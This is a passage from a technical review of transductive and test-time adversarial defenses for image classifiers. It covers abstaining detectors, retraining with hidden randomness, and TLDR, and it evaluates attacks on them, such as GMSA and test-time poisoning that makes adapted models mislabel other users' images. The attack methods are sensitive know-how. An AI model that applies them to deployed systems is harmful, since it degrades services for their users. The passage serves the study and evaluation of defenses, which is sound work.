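URejectron may abstain, so an attacker can make it fail either by getting it to accept inputs it misclassifies or by making it refuse harmless ones. Chen and colleagues did both in an experiment with a deep network and images of ten kinds of German traffic sign. They used the same shortcut as in the experiment on handwritten letters, a single discriminator that learns to tell the received images from 63,000 training images. The classifier labeled 99.6% of ordinary images in a validation set correctly.

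Half of the images in each received batch were attacked. When Chen and colleagues made these with PGD and a budget of 8/255, the classifier labeled only 3.7% of them correctly, but the discriminator worked as intended. They then used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a very small change that still causes a mistake. The classifier mislabeled all of these images, and the discriminator let many through. This is understandable, since PGD generally uses much of its budget even when a smaller change would work, and larger changes are easier to detect.

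Slightly brightening the ordinary images in the batch caused the second kind of failure. The classifier labeled 98.9% of the brightened images correctly, but URejectron rejected them all. Neither attack accounted for the discriminator's training.

The mistakes that got through don't contradict the theorem, which bounds the number of wrong answers on any batch. The bound is too loose to be informative for a network this flexible, and the theorem doesn't cover the shortcut of using a single discriminator.

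The theorem doesn't limit abstentions on altered inputs, so the brightened signs wouldn't contradict it even if all its conditions held. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in the earlier paper that the guarantee doesn't cover this failure. If a phone maker changed its camera's default exposure, the photograph service might decline every picture from that phone.

### Other defenses, then and since

Croce and colleagues independently retested nine other defenses that optimize at test time. Most clean the input and leave the network unchanged, so the results are mainly evidence about how researchers test such defenses. All nine original evaluations had overstated robust accuracy, four of them by more than half. Five of the defenses used an already robust base model. Four of those five made it less robust, and the fifth made no difference.

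The defense by Mao and colleagues is the closest of the nine to the transductive setting, because it uses other images in the batch when it cleans each one. Its reported robust accuracy was 63.8%, but Croce and colleagues measured 58.4%, compared with 59.4% for its base model. They let the attacker alter the whole batch, which might have been unfair to the defense, so they also tried a version with comparison images that the attacker could neither see nor change. That version still did no better than the base model, even against transfer attacks. They reduced the batch from 512 images to 50 to save memory, which may have hurt the defense.

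Newer defenses are still tested unevenly. *ATAC* was tested against attacks on its complete procedure, but the evaluation in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* leaves out attacks that differentiate through the adaptation. Such attacks can be hard to build, but FPA and GMSA don't need gradients through the adaptation. Leaving out attacks that plan for the adaptation would have made little difference for DENT. But for RMC+ and domain-adversarial training, even an evaluation that included FPA would have shown large gains over adversarial training, and those gains disappeared under GMSA.

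## Retraining with randomness the attacker cannot see

Transductive adversarial training, one of the defenses that Chen and colleagues tested, kept a clear gain under GMSA. The defender waits for the batch and then adversarially trains a network from scratch, using new random choices, including the starting weights, that the attacker can't see.

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the retrained network labeled 54.1% of images correctly under the strongest attack tried, compared with 45.3% for a fixed adversarially trained network under AutoAttack. On MNIST, the figure rose from 86.6% to 94.3%. Retraining didn't reduce accuracy on clean images. Despite the defense's name, the network probably learns nothing from the batch.

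### The attack on ten networks

The attacker can't reproduce the network that will classify the images, but can train others like it. Chen and colleagues attacked the defense as follows.

1. Train ten networks with the defender's procedure, each with its own random choices.
2. For each test image, use PGD to find a permitted version that does well against all ten. The attacker can maximize either the average of the ten losses (GMSA-AVG) or the smallest of them (GMSA-MIN).
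3. Train an eleventh network from scratch, again with new random choices, and score it on the altered images.

The new network correctly classified 59.1% of CIFAR-10 images computed against a single network. Attacking ten networks lowered this to 54.1% with the average and 57.8% with the minimum. Chen and colleagues found it somewhat surprising that the altered images didn't transfer better.

### Whether the test images enter the training

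The published training recipe specifies the network, the number of epochs, the learning rate and the mix of clean and perturbed training examples, but not how to use the received images. Adversarial training needs labels to compute its loss, so the defender would have to guess the labels of these images or add a loss that works without labels, and the recipe includes neither. Chen and colleagues also attribute the defense's effect to when the random choices are made, not to anything the network learns from the batch.

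Their introduction is less clear. It describes retraining "on a new batch of test-time data", which could mean training on those images or just retraining whenever a batch arrives. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2024) supports the second reading. It cites the defense as a precedent for using private randomness, but presents training on the test inputs as a new component of its own method. The 2022 paper's five authors all worked on this later paper too.

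If the training ignores the batch, its timing doesn't matter. The photograph service could train a network a month earlier and keep it hidden and unused until tonight. The attacker would know just as little about it, and its expected robust accuracy would be the same. The gain would then come from hiding the network, and retraining after the attack would be just one way to do that.

### Separating the two explanations

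An experiment could separate the effect of hidden randomness from the effect of learning from the batch by testing four defenses:

| | Attacker knows the random choices | Attacker doesn't know them |
|---|---|---|
| Training ignores the batch | Ordinary fixed network | Plain retraining |
| Training uses the batch | Batch learning with a public seed | Batch learning with a hidden seed |

The difference across the top row measures what hiding the random choices adds. The difference down each column measures what the batch adds, with the choices hidden in the right-hand column and public in the left. When the seed is public, the attacker must be able to rerun the defender's training exactly. All four tests should use the same network and equally thorough attacks.

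Palumbo and colleagues ran the comparison in the right-hand column as part of a study of a larger defense. They trained small networks with fresh randomness, once on the labeled data alone and once with an added term for the received images. That term penalizes the network if a small change to a received image changes its label. This is close to what Montasser and colleagues had suggested for deep networks. The defender uses the term only in the second half of training, after the network has learned from labeled images. The networks had to label every image, and their robust accuracies, in percent, were:

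| | CIFAR-10, GMSA-AVG | CIFAR-10, GMSA-MIN | MNIST, GMSA-AVG | MNIST, GMSA-MIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training ignores the batch | 51.6 | 55.6 | 93.5 | 94.2 |
| Training uses the batch | 51.6 | 60.1 | 90.0 | 91.4 |

Under the stronger attack, using the batch did not change accuracy on CIFAR-10 and lowered it by 3.5 points on MNIST. An evaluator who ran only GMSA-MIN would have concluded that using the batch raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.5 points.

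Palumbo and colleagues suggest that knowing the test images is less useful on MNIST because robust predictions are easier there. That could explain why there was no gain, but not why accuracy fell. Accuracy may have fallen because the added term reinforces whatever label the network currently gives an image. If the attacker has already altered a handwritten 4 so that the network classifies it as a 9, the defender trains the network to classify everything near that image as a 9.

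These results cover only one way of using the batch, with a single weight on the added term, so another method might do better. But they show that this kind of network can reach about 52% on CIFAR-10 without learning from the batch. They are also the closest thing to a replication of the 2022 result, though not an independent one.

### A weaker attack on the retrained network

Part of the reported gain may come from testing the fixed and retrained networks with different attacks. Chen and colleagues used AutoAttack on the fixed network, but their strongest attack on the retrained network was PGD with a single loss function and no restarts.

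In Palumbo and colleagues' results, the apparent gain from retraining depends on which attack sets the baseline. Their fixed, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 44.8% under AutoAttack and 47.8% under PGD. Retraining without the batch gave 51.6% under GMSA-AVG, which also relies on PGD. If the networks are comparable, retraining gained 6.8 points over the AutoAttack baseline but only 3.8 over the PGD one. Chen and colleagues' two papers show a similar difference between the attacks for what appears to be the same fixed network, which scored 41.1% under PGD in 2021 and 39.5% under AutoAttack in 2022.

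Chen and colleagues also attacked the retrained network less thoroughly than they attacked DENT. They ran PGD 14 times on each image against DENT, but only once per image for each batch they computed against the retrained network. An evaluator could run a more thorough attack by averaging the outputs of the ten networks, treating the average as one fixed model and running all of AutoAttack's methods on it. The evaluator would have to keep the most damaging version of every image, including images that the average still labels correctly.

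### Matching the features of training and test images

Chen and colleagues' 2021 paper reports a similar gain for a defense that clearly does use the batch. Adversarial Training via Representation Matching (ATRM) combines adversarial training with the idea behind domain-adversarial training. The defender minimizes

(loss on perturbed training images) + α × (distance between the features of those images and the features of the received images).

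ATRM also uses a discriminator for the distance term, but it compares the batch with perturbed training images instead of clean ones. If the attacker has altered every upload, perturbed images should resemble the uploads more closely, so the encoder doesn't have to make attacked images look like clean ones.

Chen and colleagues report that ATRM raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41.1% to 53.5%, and on MNIST from 91.6% to 94.3%. The lower figures are for a fixed adversarially trained network under PGD. The gain on CIFAR-10 is larger than the 8.8 points from plain retraining, but the two defenses end up at almost the same accuracy (in percent):

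| Defense | Clean images | PGD, transferred | FPA | GMSA-AVG | GMSA-MIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retraining, CIFAR-10 | 88.5 | 59.1 | 58.6 | 54.1 | 57.8 |
| ATRM, CIFAR-10 | 85.1 | 60.7 | 61.6 | 53.5 | 57.7 |
| Plain retraining, MNIST | 99.1 | 96.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 | 95.5 |
| ATRM, MNIST | 99.0 | 95.6 | 95.2 | 94.3 | 95.2 |

ATRM's gain on CIFAR-10 is larger because its fixed baseline was lower. The two experiments used different networks and training settings, so we can't rule out from the table that feature matching helped a weaker network catch up. On MNIST, plain retraining gained more than ATRM, 7.7 points compared with 5.4, measured from AutoAttack baselines.

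ATRM also uses fresh private randomness. The natural control would be to set α to zero, which removes the feature matching and leaves plain retraining of the same network. The 2021 paper doesn't report this test, so its result can't show that the features of the test images contributed anything.

### When hiding the choice of network helps

Game theory calls a definite choice a pure strategy and a random choice among several a mixed strategy. A published network is a pure strategy. Retraining with hidden random choices is a mixed strategy over all the networks that the procedure might produce. Suppose the training ignores the batch, and let q(x′) be the share of these networks that mislabel the altered image x′. The attacker's best reply is to find, for each image,

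the permitted x′ with the largest q(x′).

An attacker who knew which network the defender would use could choose a different x′ for each one. Hiding the choice of network therefore helps to the extent that fooling different networks takes different perturbations.

Suppose there are three equally likely networks and the attacker can turn a picture into any of three altered versions. In the table, each version fools only one network in the first case and two in the second:

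| | Error if the attacker knows the network | Error if the choice is hidden | Error of a public majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each version fools one network | 100% | 33% | 0% |
| Each version fools two networks | 100% | 67% | 100% |

If a fourth version fooled all three networks, the error would be 100% in every column. Adversarial examples often transfer between networks trained on the same data, which limits how much the defender can gain by hiding the choice.

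The public vote is worth testing because it needs no secrecy and no retraining. It fails when a single altered version fools at least half of the networks, so its error rate is at most twice that of the hidden choice. It can be much lower, as in the first row. Chen and colleagues didn't compare their defense with such a vote.

The minimax theorem guarantees good results for the best possible mixture, but retraining doesn't optimize the mixture. The random starting weights and the order of the training images determine how likely each network is. To get a better mixture, a defender could train networks to fail on different perturbations. Mixing can be worse than publishing one network if that network is much more robust than the others.

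### Whether more surrogate networks would close the gap

The attacker can't calculate q(x′) exactly, because there are too many possible networks. GMSA-AVG estimates the average loss from ten of them. In experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Palumbo and colleagues, it was stronger than GMSA-MIN against plain retraining, probably because an average over networks is closer to the attacker's real objective.

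The estimate can still be wrong. With only ten networks, PGD may overfit, finding a perturbation that fools those ten but not others. PGD also maximizes the average loss rather than the share of networks fooled. If three networks are already badly wrong about a picture, it can raise the average by making them even more wrong without fooling a fourth. A loss that stops growing once a network has made a mistake would avoid this second problem.

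An evaluator can check for overfitting by comparing two error rates. If the attacker finds the best perturbation for its K networks, then on average

error on the K attacked networks ≥ error under the best possible attack ≥ error on a new network.

The left inequality holds because the attacker has fitted the perturbation to those K networks, and the right one holds because no perturbation can beat the best one. More networks might help the attacker if the two outer error rates differ widely, but can't help much if the rates are nearly equal. For plain retraining, Chen and colleagues report only the error on a new network. PGD also doesn't always find the best perturbation, so in practice the comparison would be a useful check but not a proof.

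They tested attacks on one network and on ten, which is too few settings to establish a trend. For a rough estimate, suppose accuracy on the new network falls toward a limit, and its distance from that limit shrinks in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of networks attacked. The CIFAR-10 figures of 59.1% and 54.1% would then give a limit of about 53.6%. If the distance shrinks with 1/√K instead, the limit is about 51.8%. Both are above the fixed network's 45.3%, so adding networks alone might not remove the whole gain. A better search for each perturbation might remove more of it. More PGD steps would probably help less than restarts and a better loss, since the CIFAR-10 attack already took 100 steps of 1/255 within a budget of 8/255.

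Chen and colleagues also trained ATRM five times on the same attacked batch with different random seeds, and its robust accuracy varied little. This makes a lucky draw unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the networks fail on the same images. The score would be 54% each time if the same 46% of images fooled every network, and it would stay close to 54% if each image fooled a different random 46% of the networks. Hiding the randomness from the attacker would make no difference in the first case but a large difference in the second. To tell the two cases apart, evaluators need to record each network's result on each image.

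The difference also matters when an attacker can try again. Suppose an altered photograph fools 46% of the networks that the service might train. If the service trains a new network each night, an attacker who sends the photograph on five nights has a 95% chance of getting it through at least once. If the network were fixed, sending the same photograph again would never help.

### The cost of a training run for every batch

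Chen and colleagues trained each CIFAR-10 network for 110 epochs, with half of the training examples perturbed by ten PGD steps. With 50,000 training images, this takes about 33 million gradient calculations. The defender therefore performs about 3,300 gradient calculations per image for a batch of 10,000 images, or about 260,000 per image for a batch of 128. An ordinary adversarially trained network needs the same training only once and can then classify any number of batches.

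If the training ignores the batch, the attacker can train its ten networks in advance, all at the same time, and reuse them every night. Computing one altered picture against all ten then takes about 1,000 gradient calculations. After ten nights, a service that retrains every night would have done as much training as the attacker, who wouldn't need to train any more networks.

Training on the batch removes this advantage, because the attacker must rerun the training for each candidate batch. Learning from the test images could therefore deter an attacker with little time or computing power, even if it doesn't improve robust accuracy against one with plenty of both. It also makes the defense harder to evaluate, and Palumbo and colleagues report that attacking and evaluating their own takes an extreme amount of computation. They estimate that training it takes at most twice as much computation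 as ordinary adversarial training, but the defender has to repeat the training for every batch. They recommend such methods for services that don't need quick answers and can collect batches about as large as the training set.

### What the answers reveal

To get the benefit of hidden randomness with less training, a service could train one secret network and keep it for a month. On the first night, it would be as well protected as a service using plain retraining. But uploaders could learn something about the network from each answer. An attacker could train a hundred networks of its own, see which ones agree best with the service's answers and give those more weight in the next attack. It could also alter a picture slightly, submit it again and use the new answer to find the network's decision boundary.

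Retraining every night makes most of this information useless by the next day. Only information about the training procedure stays useful, and the attacker already has that. Within a single night, early answers can still help later attackers if the service trains a network in the evening and answers uploads one by one. If it instead releases all the labels together after everyone has uploaded, nobody can use them against that night's network.

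The one-round game doesn't measure this risk, because it ends as soon as the referee has scored the batch. The results of 54.1% for plain retraining and 53.5% for ATRM therefore don't show how long a secret network would stay protected once it starts returning labels. To find out, evaluators would have to let the attacker submit pictures, see the labels and try again, and measure how robust accuracy falls as the number of returned labels grows. The service could use those measurements to decide how often a new training run is worth its cost.

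## Combining retraining with abstention in deep networks

Retrained networks that had to label every CIFAR-10 image reached robust accuracies of about 52% to 54%. Palumbo and colleagues developed TLDR (Transductive Learning Defense with Rejection), which retrains on the received batch with private randomness and may also abstain. They report 81.6% at the same budget of 8/255, and 57.9% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. Most of the improvement depends on the scoring rule, which counts an abstention as correct if the image was altered and as an error if it wasn't.

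The workshop paper *Best of Both Worlds* (Palumbo, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had already proposed a defense of this kind and an attack designed for it. The theory behind the defense adapts a result whose discoverer had used it to cast doubt on other defenses.

### Exchanging abstentions for radius

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) compared selective classifiers, which can abstain, with ordinary ones, which always answer. A selective classifier withstands attacks on an image if it labels the clean image correctly and, on every permitted version, either gives the right label or abstains. Tramèr proved that one can turn any fixed selective classifier that withstands perturbations of size ε into an ordinary classifier that withstands those of size ε/2.

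The ordinary classifier uses the selective classifier's label whenever there is one. If the selective classifier abstains, the ordinary classifier searches within ε/2 of the received image for an image that the selective classifier does label, and uses that label. The search succeeds because the clean image lies within ε/2 of the received image. Any image it finds lies within ε of the clean image, where the selective classifier never gives a wrong label.

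The construction also works in reverse. Given an ordinary classifier that withstands perturbations of size ε/2, the defender abstains whenever some image within ε/2 of the received one gets a different label. If the attacker has moved the image by up to ε, the point halfway between the clean and received images is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier labels it correctly. If the classifier gives the same label to everything within ε/2 of the received image, that label must therefore be correct.

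Both constructions require a search that nobody can carry out exactly for a large neural network, but neither requires more training data. Tramèr argued that robust classifiers seem to be limited by data rather than computing power. A claim about a selective classifier at 8/255 therefore deserves as much skepticism as the same claim about an ordinary classifier at 4/255. He made this comparison for 14 published detection defenses, and 12 implied ordinary classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One defense claimed 75% on CIFAR-10, while the best ordinary classifier at half the radius reached 30%. Other researchers broke many of these defenses with stronger attacks.

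### A guarantee based on intermediate inputs

Palumbo and colleagues use the reverse construction with thirds instead of halves. Let x be a clean input, z the version the defender receives, and q the point a third of the way from x to z. Suppose a classifier h labels q correctly and gives the same label to every point within ε/3 of q. The defender outputs h(z) if h is constant within ε/3 of z, and abstains otherwise.

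For example, let ε = 3, let x be 0 with a negative label, and suppose the attacker moves it to 3. Then q is 1, and h labels everything from 0 to 2 negative. The defender checks the numbers from 2 to 4. Since 2 belongs to both ranges, if h is constant from 2 to 4, it must label them all negative, and the defender answers correctly. If h has its threshold at 2.5, the defender abstains. When the attacker does not move x, all three points coincide, and the defender answers correctly.

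The theorem assumes two possible labels, n training examples, n test inputs, and some classifier in the class that is correct on everything within 2ε/3 of every clean input. With probability at least 1 − δ,

share of the batch that counts as an error ≤ (d log2(2n) + log2(1/δ)) / n

for every batch the attacker could send, provided the defender finds a suitable classifier. The bound is the same as for Montasser and colleagues' learner, which always answers but needs a classifier that is correct out to 2ε.

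The difficulty is finding a suitable classifier. The defender doesn't know x, so it has to allow for every possible q, which it can do with a classifier that is constant within ε of every received input. The defender can be sure of finding one if some classifier is correct out to 2ε, which is Montasser and colleagues' condition again. If it finds one, it never abstains on the batch, because a classifier that is constant within ε of z is also constant within ε/3 of z.

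Abstention matters only in the theorem's other case, where the defender tries all possible intermediate inputs and only one classifier ever passes the checks. Palumbo and colleagues give an example in which negatives are at −1, positives are at 1, thresholds must be whole numbers, and the attacker can move an input by just under 1.5. The attacker can move everything to 0, so a defender who must answer gets about half of a large batch wrong. Only a threshold at 0 passes the checks, and a defender who abstains within 0.5 of it makes no errors under the scoring rule. The training examples alone determine this threshold, so the gain comes entirely from abstaining.

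The 2026 theorems for fixed classifiers further weaken the case for using the batch. If some classifier in the class is correct out to ε/2, a defender can learn a fixed classifier for that radius with an error of order d/n, then apply Tramèr's reverse construction to get a selective classifier for radius ε with an error of the same order. This requires a weaker assumption than a classifier correct out to 2ε/3, and it doesn't use the batch. Palumbo and colleagues' bound for fixed classifiers that may abstain was still exponential.

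### How TLDR trains and abstains

The defender trains a network to reduce

(average loss on clean training images) + (average loss on perturbed training images) + λ × (average loss on perturbed received images).

The last term is the same as in the tests of retrained networks that could not abstain, with the network's current labels in place of the correct ones. Palumbo and colleagues set λ to 0.176.

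They also tested when to add this term, using artificial data with 100 classes. Robust accuracy was 17.1% without the term, 15.3% with it present from the beginning, and 17.7% with it added halfway through, so even the best schedule gained only 0.6 points from the received inputs.

The defender runs PGD around each received image to look for a nearby image with a different label, and abstains if it finds one. The theory suggests searching within a third of the attacker's budget, but Palumbo and colleagues use a quarter, or 2/255. PGD can miss a nearby image with a different label, so the defender may answer when it should abstain according to the theory.

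### An attack that avoids abstentions

To cause a mistake on an altered image, the attacker has to make the defender mislabel it and keep it far enough from the boundary between labels that the defender won't abstain. An attack that only raises the ordinary loss can leave images too close to the boundary.

Palumbo and colleagues therefore designed a new loss. For an altered image z, let p be the image within the defender's search radius on which the network's two most likely labels are closest in probability. The attacker maximizes

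(loss on the correct label at z) + λ′ × (distance from z to p).

If the boundary lies outside the search radius, p tends to be as far from z as the search allows, but p is close to z if the boundary is. The attacker sets λ′ to zero while the network still labels the image correctly, because the image has to cross a boundary before it can move away from one.

In the full attack, the attacker uses this loss in GMSA and also decides which images to leave unaltered. If more of the earlier networks fail on the clean image than on the altered one, the attacker sends the clean image, because abstaining on a clean image counts as an error.

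On CIFAR-10, a small network with TLDR scored 73.9% under this attack. It scored 85.3% under GMSA with the ordinary loss, which was higher than under any of the transfer attacks. Transferred AutoAttack images reduced the score to 75.6%, even though AutoAttack accounts for neither abstention nor retraining. The score under the planned attack was less than two points lower than under this standard one, so a better attack may be possible.

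Palumbo and colleagues also checked their loss with a test that plants a known weakness in a fixed network. The attack found the weakness in about 97% of trials on CIFAR-10 and in 94% to 95% on MNIST, where two of the three settings were below the 95% pass mark. This test doesn't involve retraining, which is the harder part of attacking TLDR.

### What each part contributes

The following are scores for the small CIFAR-10 network, in percent. In the right-hand column, abstentions on altered images count as correct.

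| | Must answer | May abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed network | 44.8 | 63.4 |
| Retrained without the batch | 51.6 | 72.5 |
| Retrained on the batch | 51.6 | 73.9 |

When a network retrained without the batch is allowed to abstain, its score rises by about 21 points. Training on the batch adds another 1.4 points, and the defender abstains on 20.8% of images, up from 17.9%. On MNIST, training on the batch lowers the score from 97.5% to 96.7%.

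The benefit of adding retraining to abstention is harder to measure because results vary for fixed networks that can abstain. Besides the 63.4% in the table, Palumbo and colleagues report 45.8% for a fixed network in their comparison of attack losses, and 56.4% for one trained with smaller perturbations. Retraining without the batch gained between 9 and 27 points, depending on which of these results is the baseline.

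The headline results come from a much larger network, for which Palumbo and colleagues don't report these separate tests. It scores 81.6% on CIFAR-10 and 57.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 71.1% and 42.7% for the best fixed networks they cite. Both fixed networks had to classify every image.

In the same tests, URejectron scored 14.5% on CIFAR-10. Its best setting there turned abstention off, and the other settings scored close to zero.

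### How the scoring rule moves the result

A selective classifier's score depends on how abstentions are penalized. Traditional tests in effect treat every abstention as an error. The rule that Palumbo and colleagues use removes the penalty if the image has been altered at all, even by the smallest possible change to one pixel. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) proposes a penalty that never rises, and may fall, as the perturbation grows. Abstaining on a slightly altered image then carries a high penalty, because the defender should usually be able to classify it, while abstaining on a strongly altered one can carry a low penalty.

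Suppose the photograph service receives 1,000 pictures, with these results:

| | Labeled correctly | Abstained | Labeled wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 unaltered pictures | 180 | 20 | 0 |
| 300 slightly altered pictures | 220 | 60 | 20 |
| 500 strongly altered pictures | 250 | 200 | 50 |

The service has filed 650 pictures correctly. It scores 65% if every abstention counts as an error, 85% if only abstentions on strongly altered pictures are exempt, and 91% if abstentions on all altered pictures are exempt.

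The service could raise its score from 91% to 98% by abstaining on every altered picture, although it would then file only 180 pictures correctly. An attacker who knew this could leave all the pictures unaltered, and if the service still abstained on a tenth of them, its score would fall to 90%. The attack on TLDR therefore has to choose which images to alter.

On MNIST, a fixed network that could abstain scored 96.8%, but it abstained on 85.2% of the images, so it labeled at most 14.8% of them correctly. A fixed network that could not abstain labeled 89.7% correctly under AutoAttack. When Palumbo and colleagues widened TLDR's search radius to the attacker's full budget, TLDR abstained on 94.9% of altered digits and 10.8% of clean ones, but its score stayed roughly the same.

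The larger CIFAR-10 network abstained on 11.1% of images. If all of those were altered, it labeled 70.5% of the batch correctly, and if none were, it labeled 81.6% correctly. On CIFAR-100, with 17.1% abstentions, the corresponding range is 40.8% to 57.9%. The lower figures are slightly below those of the best fixed networks (71.1% and 42.7%), though those networks were larger still.

Even the lower ends aren't comparable with the scores of networks that must answer, because the attacker was trying to avoid abstentions. An attacker who wanted the service to leave as many pictures as possible unfiled would push them toward the boundary, and the share labeled correctly could fall further. An abstention still stops an uploader who is trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter, so the further drop matters mainly to services where an attacker might try to overwhelm the human reviewers.

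Abstention affects one of TLDR's other results much less. When the attack was limited by the total (Euclidean) size of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel, TLDR scored 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and abstained on only 0.7% of images. It therefore labeled at least 83.8% correctly, compared with 81.3% for transductive adversarial training, which always answers.

### Comparing at half the radius

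Tramèr's result suggests that it is fairer to compare a selective classifier at 8/255 with an ordinary one at 4/255. Palumbo and colleagues' fixed networks scored almost the same in these two settings, so being able to abstain helped them about as much as halving the attacker's budget. The small CIFAR-10 network scored 56.4% both when it had to answer at 4/255 and when it could abstain at 8/255. The larger network scored 60.2% and 60.1%, and on CIFAR-100 it scored 30.7% in both cases.

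In a 2023 version of their paper, Palumbo and colleagues used this comparison as a check on TLDR. The small network's 73.9% was below the 79% that Tramèr gives at 4/255 for the best ordinary classifier trained without outside data. The larger network's 81.6% is above that figure, and they didn't repeat the check in the 2024 paper. The higher score is a reason to test the larger network with stronger attacks, but it doesn't prove that the score is too high. The 79% dates from 2021, fixed networks have improved since, and Tramèr's proof doesn't cover a classifier that changes with the batch.

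There doesn't appear to be an independent evaluation of TLDR or a published attack that breaks it. *Model Adaptation with Applications in Adversarial Robustness and Large Language Models* (Guo, 2025), a thesis by one of TLDR's designers, repeats both headline figures. Palumbo and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers can test the defense.

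## Attacks that make the adapted model fail on clean inputs

So far, the attacker has wanted the defender to mislabel the attacker's own inputs, but some attackers may want to harm other users. If the photograph service updates its model on each batch, a few hostile uploads can change how the new model labels everyone else's unaltered pictures. A fixed model doesn't carry this risk, because it labels each picture independently.

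Most of the evidence comes from test-time adaptation, which developers use to cope with ordinary changes in the inputs, such as fog, blur or bad lighting. In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong, He and colleagues (2023) trained a CIFAR-10 network that labeled 19.2% of very low-contrast images correctly. The network labeled 84.3% correctly after a method called TENT had adapted it to 40 batches of such images. TENT updates a few parameters to make the network's predictions more confident, much as DENT does. A service that turned adaptation off to avoid attacks would lose this gain in accuracy.

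### How one picture can change another's label

The most direct route is batch normalization, a step that many image networks repeat in layer after layer. For each feature value z, the network computes

(z − mean) / (standard deviation)

and then applies a learned scale and shift. A fixed network takes the mean and standard deviation from its training data. Many adaptation methods take them from the current batch instead. If fog lowers a feature by the same amount in every picture, subtracting the batch mean removes the effect.

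Suppose nine uploads have feature values 1 through 9, and the network labels a picture "dog" if its normalized value is above zero and "cat" otherwise. The mean is 5, so the network correctly labels the pictures at 6, 7, 8 and 9 as dogs. The uploader of the picture at 9 then replaces it with one at 45, which raises the mean to 9. The normalized value of the dog at 7 falls from about 0.77 to about −0.15, and the network labels it a cat, along with the dogs at 6 and 8.

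A real attacker has to produce the extreme value with a valid image, but the network's depth makes this easier. Park, Hwang and colleagues found in *MedBN* (2024) that attack images have much the same features as clean ones in the early layers and become outliers in the later ones.

The second kind of attack exploits the fact that TENT and similar methods also take a training step on each batch. A malicious input can therefore change the weights in a way that makes the model less accurate on clean inputs. If the service keeps the updated weights, later batches are affected too.

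### Attacking a neighbor in the same batch

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, were the first to study this risk systematically. (They are a different group from the designers of RMC.) Let C be the clean inputs in a batch, H the hostile ones, and θ(C, H) the model after adapting to both. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a clean picture x from C and a wrong label y′, then chooses H to

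minimize loss(θ(C, H); x, y′).

In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker instead maximizes the loss on all the clean inputs, using their correct labels.

The attacker again has to solve one optimization inside another, but this is much easier than attacking a model that is fully retrained. Most adaptation methods take only one small training step per batch, so Wu and colleagues usually ignored that step and recalculated only the normalization statistics. Ordinary PGD can then find the malicious inputs, and the attacker doesn't need to know which adaptation method the service uses.

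They tested six methods on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, standard image collections with added noise, blur, weather effects and other corruptions. Each batch contained 200 images, and the hostile ones could be any valid images. The table lists the methods from least to most vulnerable, with the percentage of trials in which the chosen clean image received the attacker's label.

| Hostile share of the batch | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
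|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | not tested | not tested | 58–81 |
| 5% | 23–26 | 26–47 | 93–99 |
| 10% | 46–55 | 72–94 | 100 |
| 20% | 83–93 | about 100 | not tested |

The indiscriminate attack also raised the error rate on clean images. When the service only recalculated the normalization statistics, 20 hostile images in a batch raised it from 48% to 79% on ImageNet-C, and 40 raised it from 11% to 28% on CIFAR-10-C.

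Attackers can make these attacks harder to notice. On ImageNet-C, 32 hostile images were still enough for nearly 100% success when each pixel could change by at most 8/255. Wu and colleagues also added a term to the targeted attack to keep the other clean images correctly labeled. On CIFAR-10-C, the attack still succeeded more than 75% of the time, while accuracy on those other images fell by only about two points. The trigger attack in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* also aims to keep other predictions looking normal, and it needs no access to the training data. A service that monitored only its average accuracy would probably miss such an attack.

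### Poisoning over successive updates

An attacker whose images never share a batch with the victim's can still do harm if the service keeps its model updates between batches. Cong and colleagues studied an attacker in this position who can't see the model, its outputs or anyone else's images. The attacker knows which adaptation method the service uses, prepares hostile images using a substitute network trained on different data, and uploads them.

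Two of their four targets adapt to one picture at a time. The first, test-time training (TTT), gives the network a second task of telling whether a picture has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. This task needs no human labels, because the service turns the pictures itself. When a picture arrives, the service trains the network's feature extractor on the rotation task and then classifies the picture. The attacker alters a picture so that the network gets the rotation wrong at all four angles. Training on that picture distorts the features that the classifier also uses. After 100 hostile pictures, accuracy on blurred CIFAR-10 images fell from 63.9% to 27.0%.

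The second method, DUA, keeps a running average of the normalization statistics. To attack it, the attacker needed only images with random noise added, without a substitute network or optimization. Ten of these images cut a CIFAR-100 network's accuracy on ordinary images from 76.2% to 41.8%.

Adapting to a single picture protects other users only if the service discards the update. TTT has a version that does this, but it gains much less accuracy from adaptation than the version that keeps its updates.

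Those tests used an unbroken stream of adversarial images. When each input had a 20% chance of being adversarial, TENT's accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and by 11.6 points on low-contrast images.

The damage also fades as the model adapts to clean pictures. Cong and colleagues gave DUA 500 hostile pictures followed by 500 clean blurred ones, and it then labeled 66.2% of blurred test images correctly, compared with 58.1% for the network without adaptation. When the order was reversed, accuracy was 44.4%. An attacker therefore has to keep uploading hostile pictures, or upload them just before the pictures they want the model to mislabel.

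### How much the attacker needs to see

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, replied that these studies had exaggerated the danger. Wu and colleagues' attacker can read the current weights and see every other picture in the batch, but users of a cloud service can normally see neither. Cong and colleagues' attacker has no such access, so Su and colleagues object instead that the hostile inputs all arrive before adaptation to clean data begins, as if one user could take over the service for a while. This objection is fair for Cong and colleagues' main tests but not for their mixed streams. Su and colleagues also argue that every query should count toward the attacker's budget, since repeated queries can raise an alarm.

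Su and colleagues then built an attack within these limits. The attacker knows the original weights, which is realistic if the service started from a public model, and sees the service's predictions on the attacker's own uploads.

1. Train a copy of the original network to match those predictions, so that it follows the service's model as it changes.
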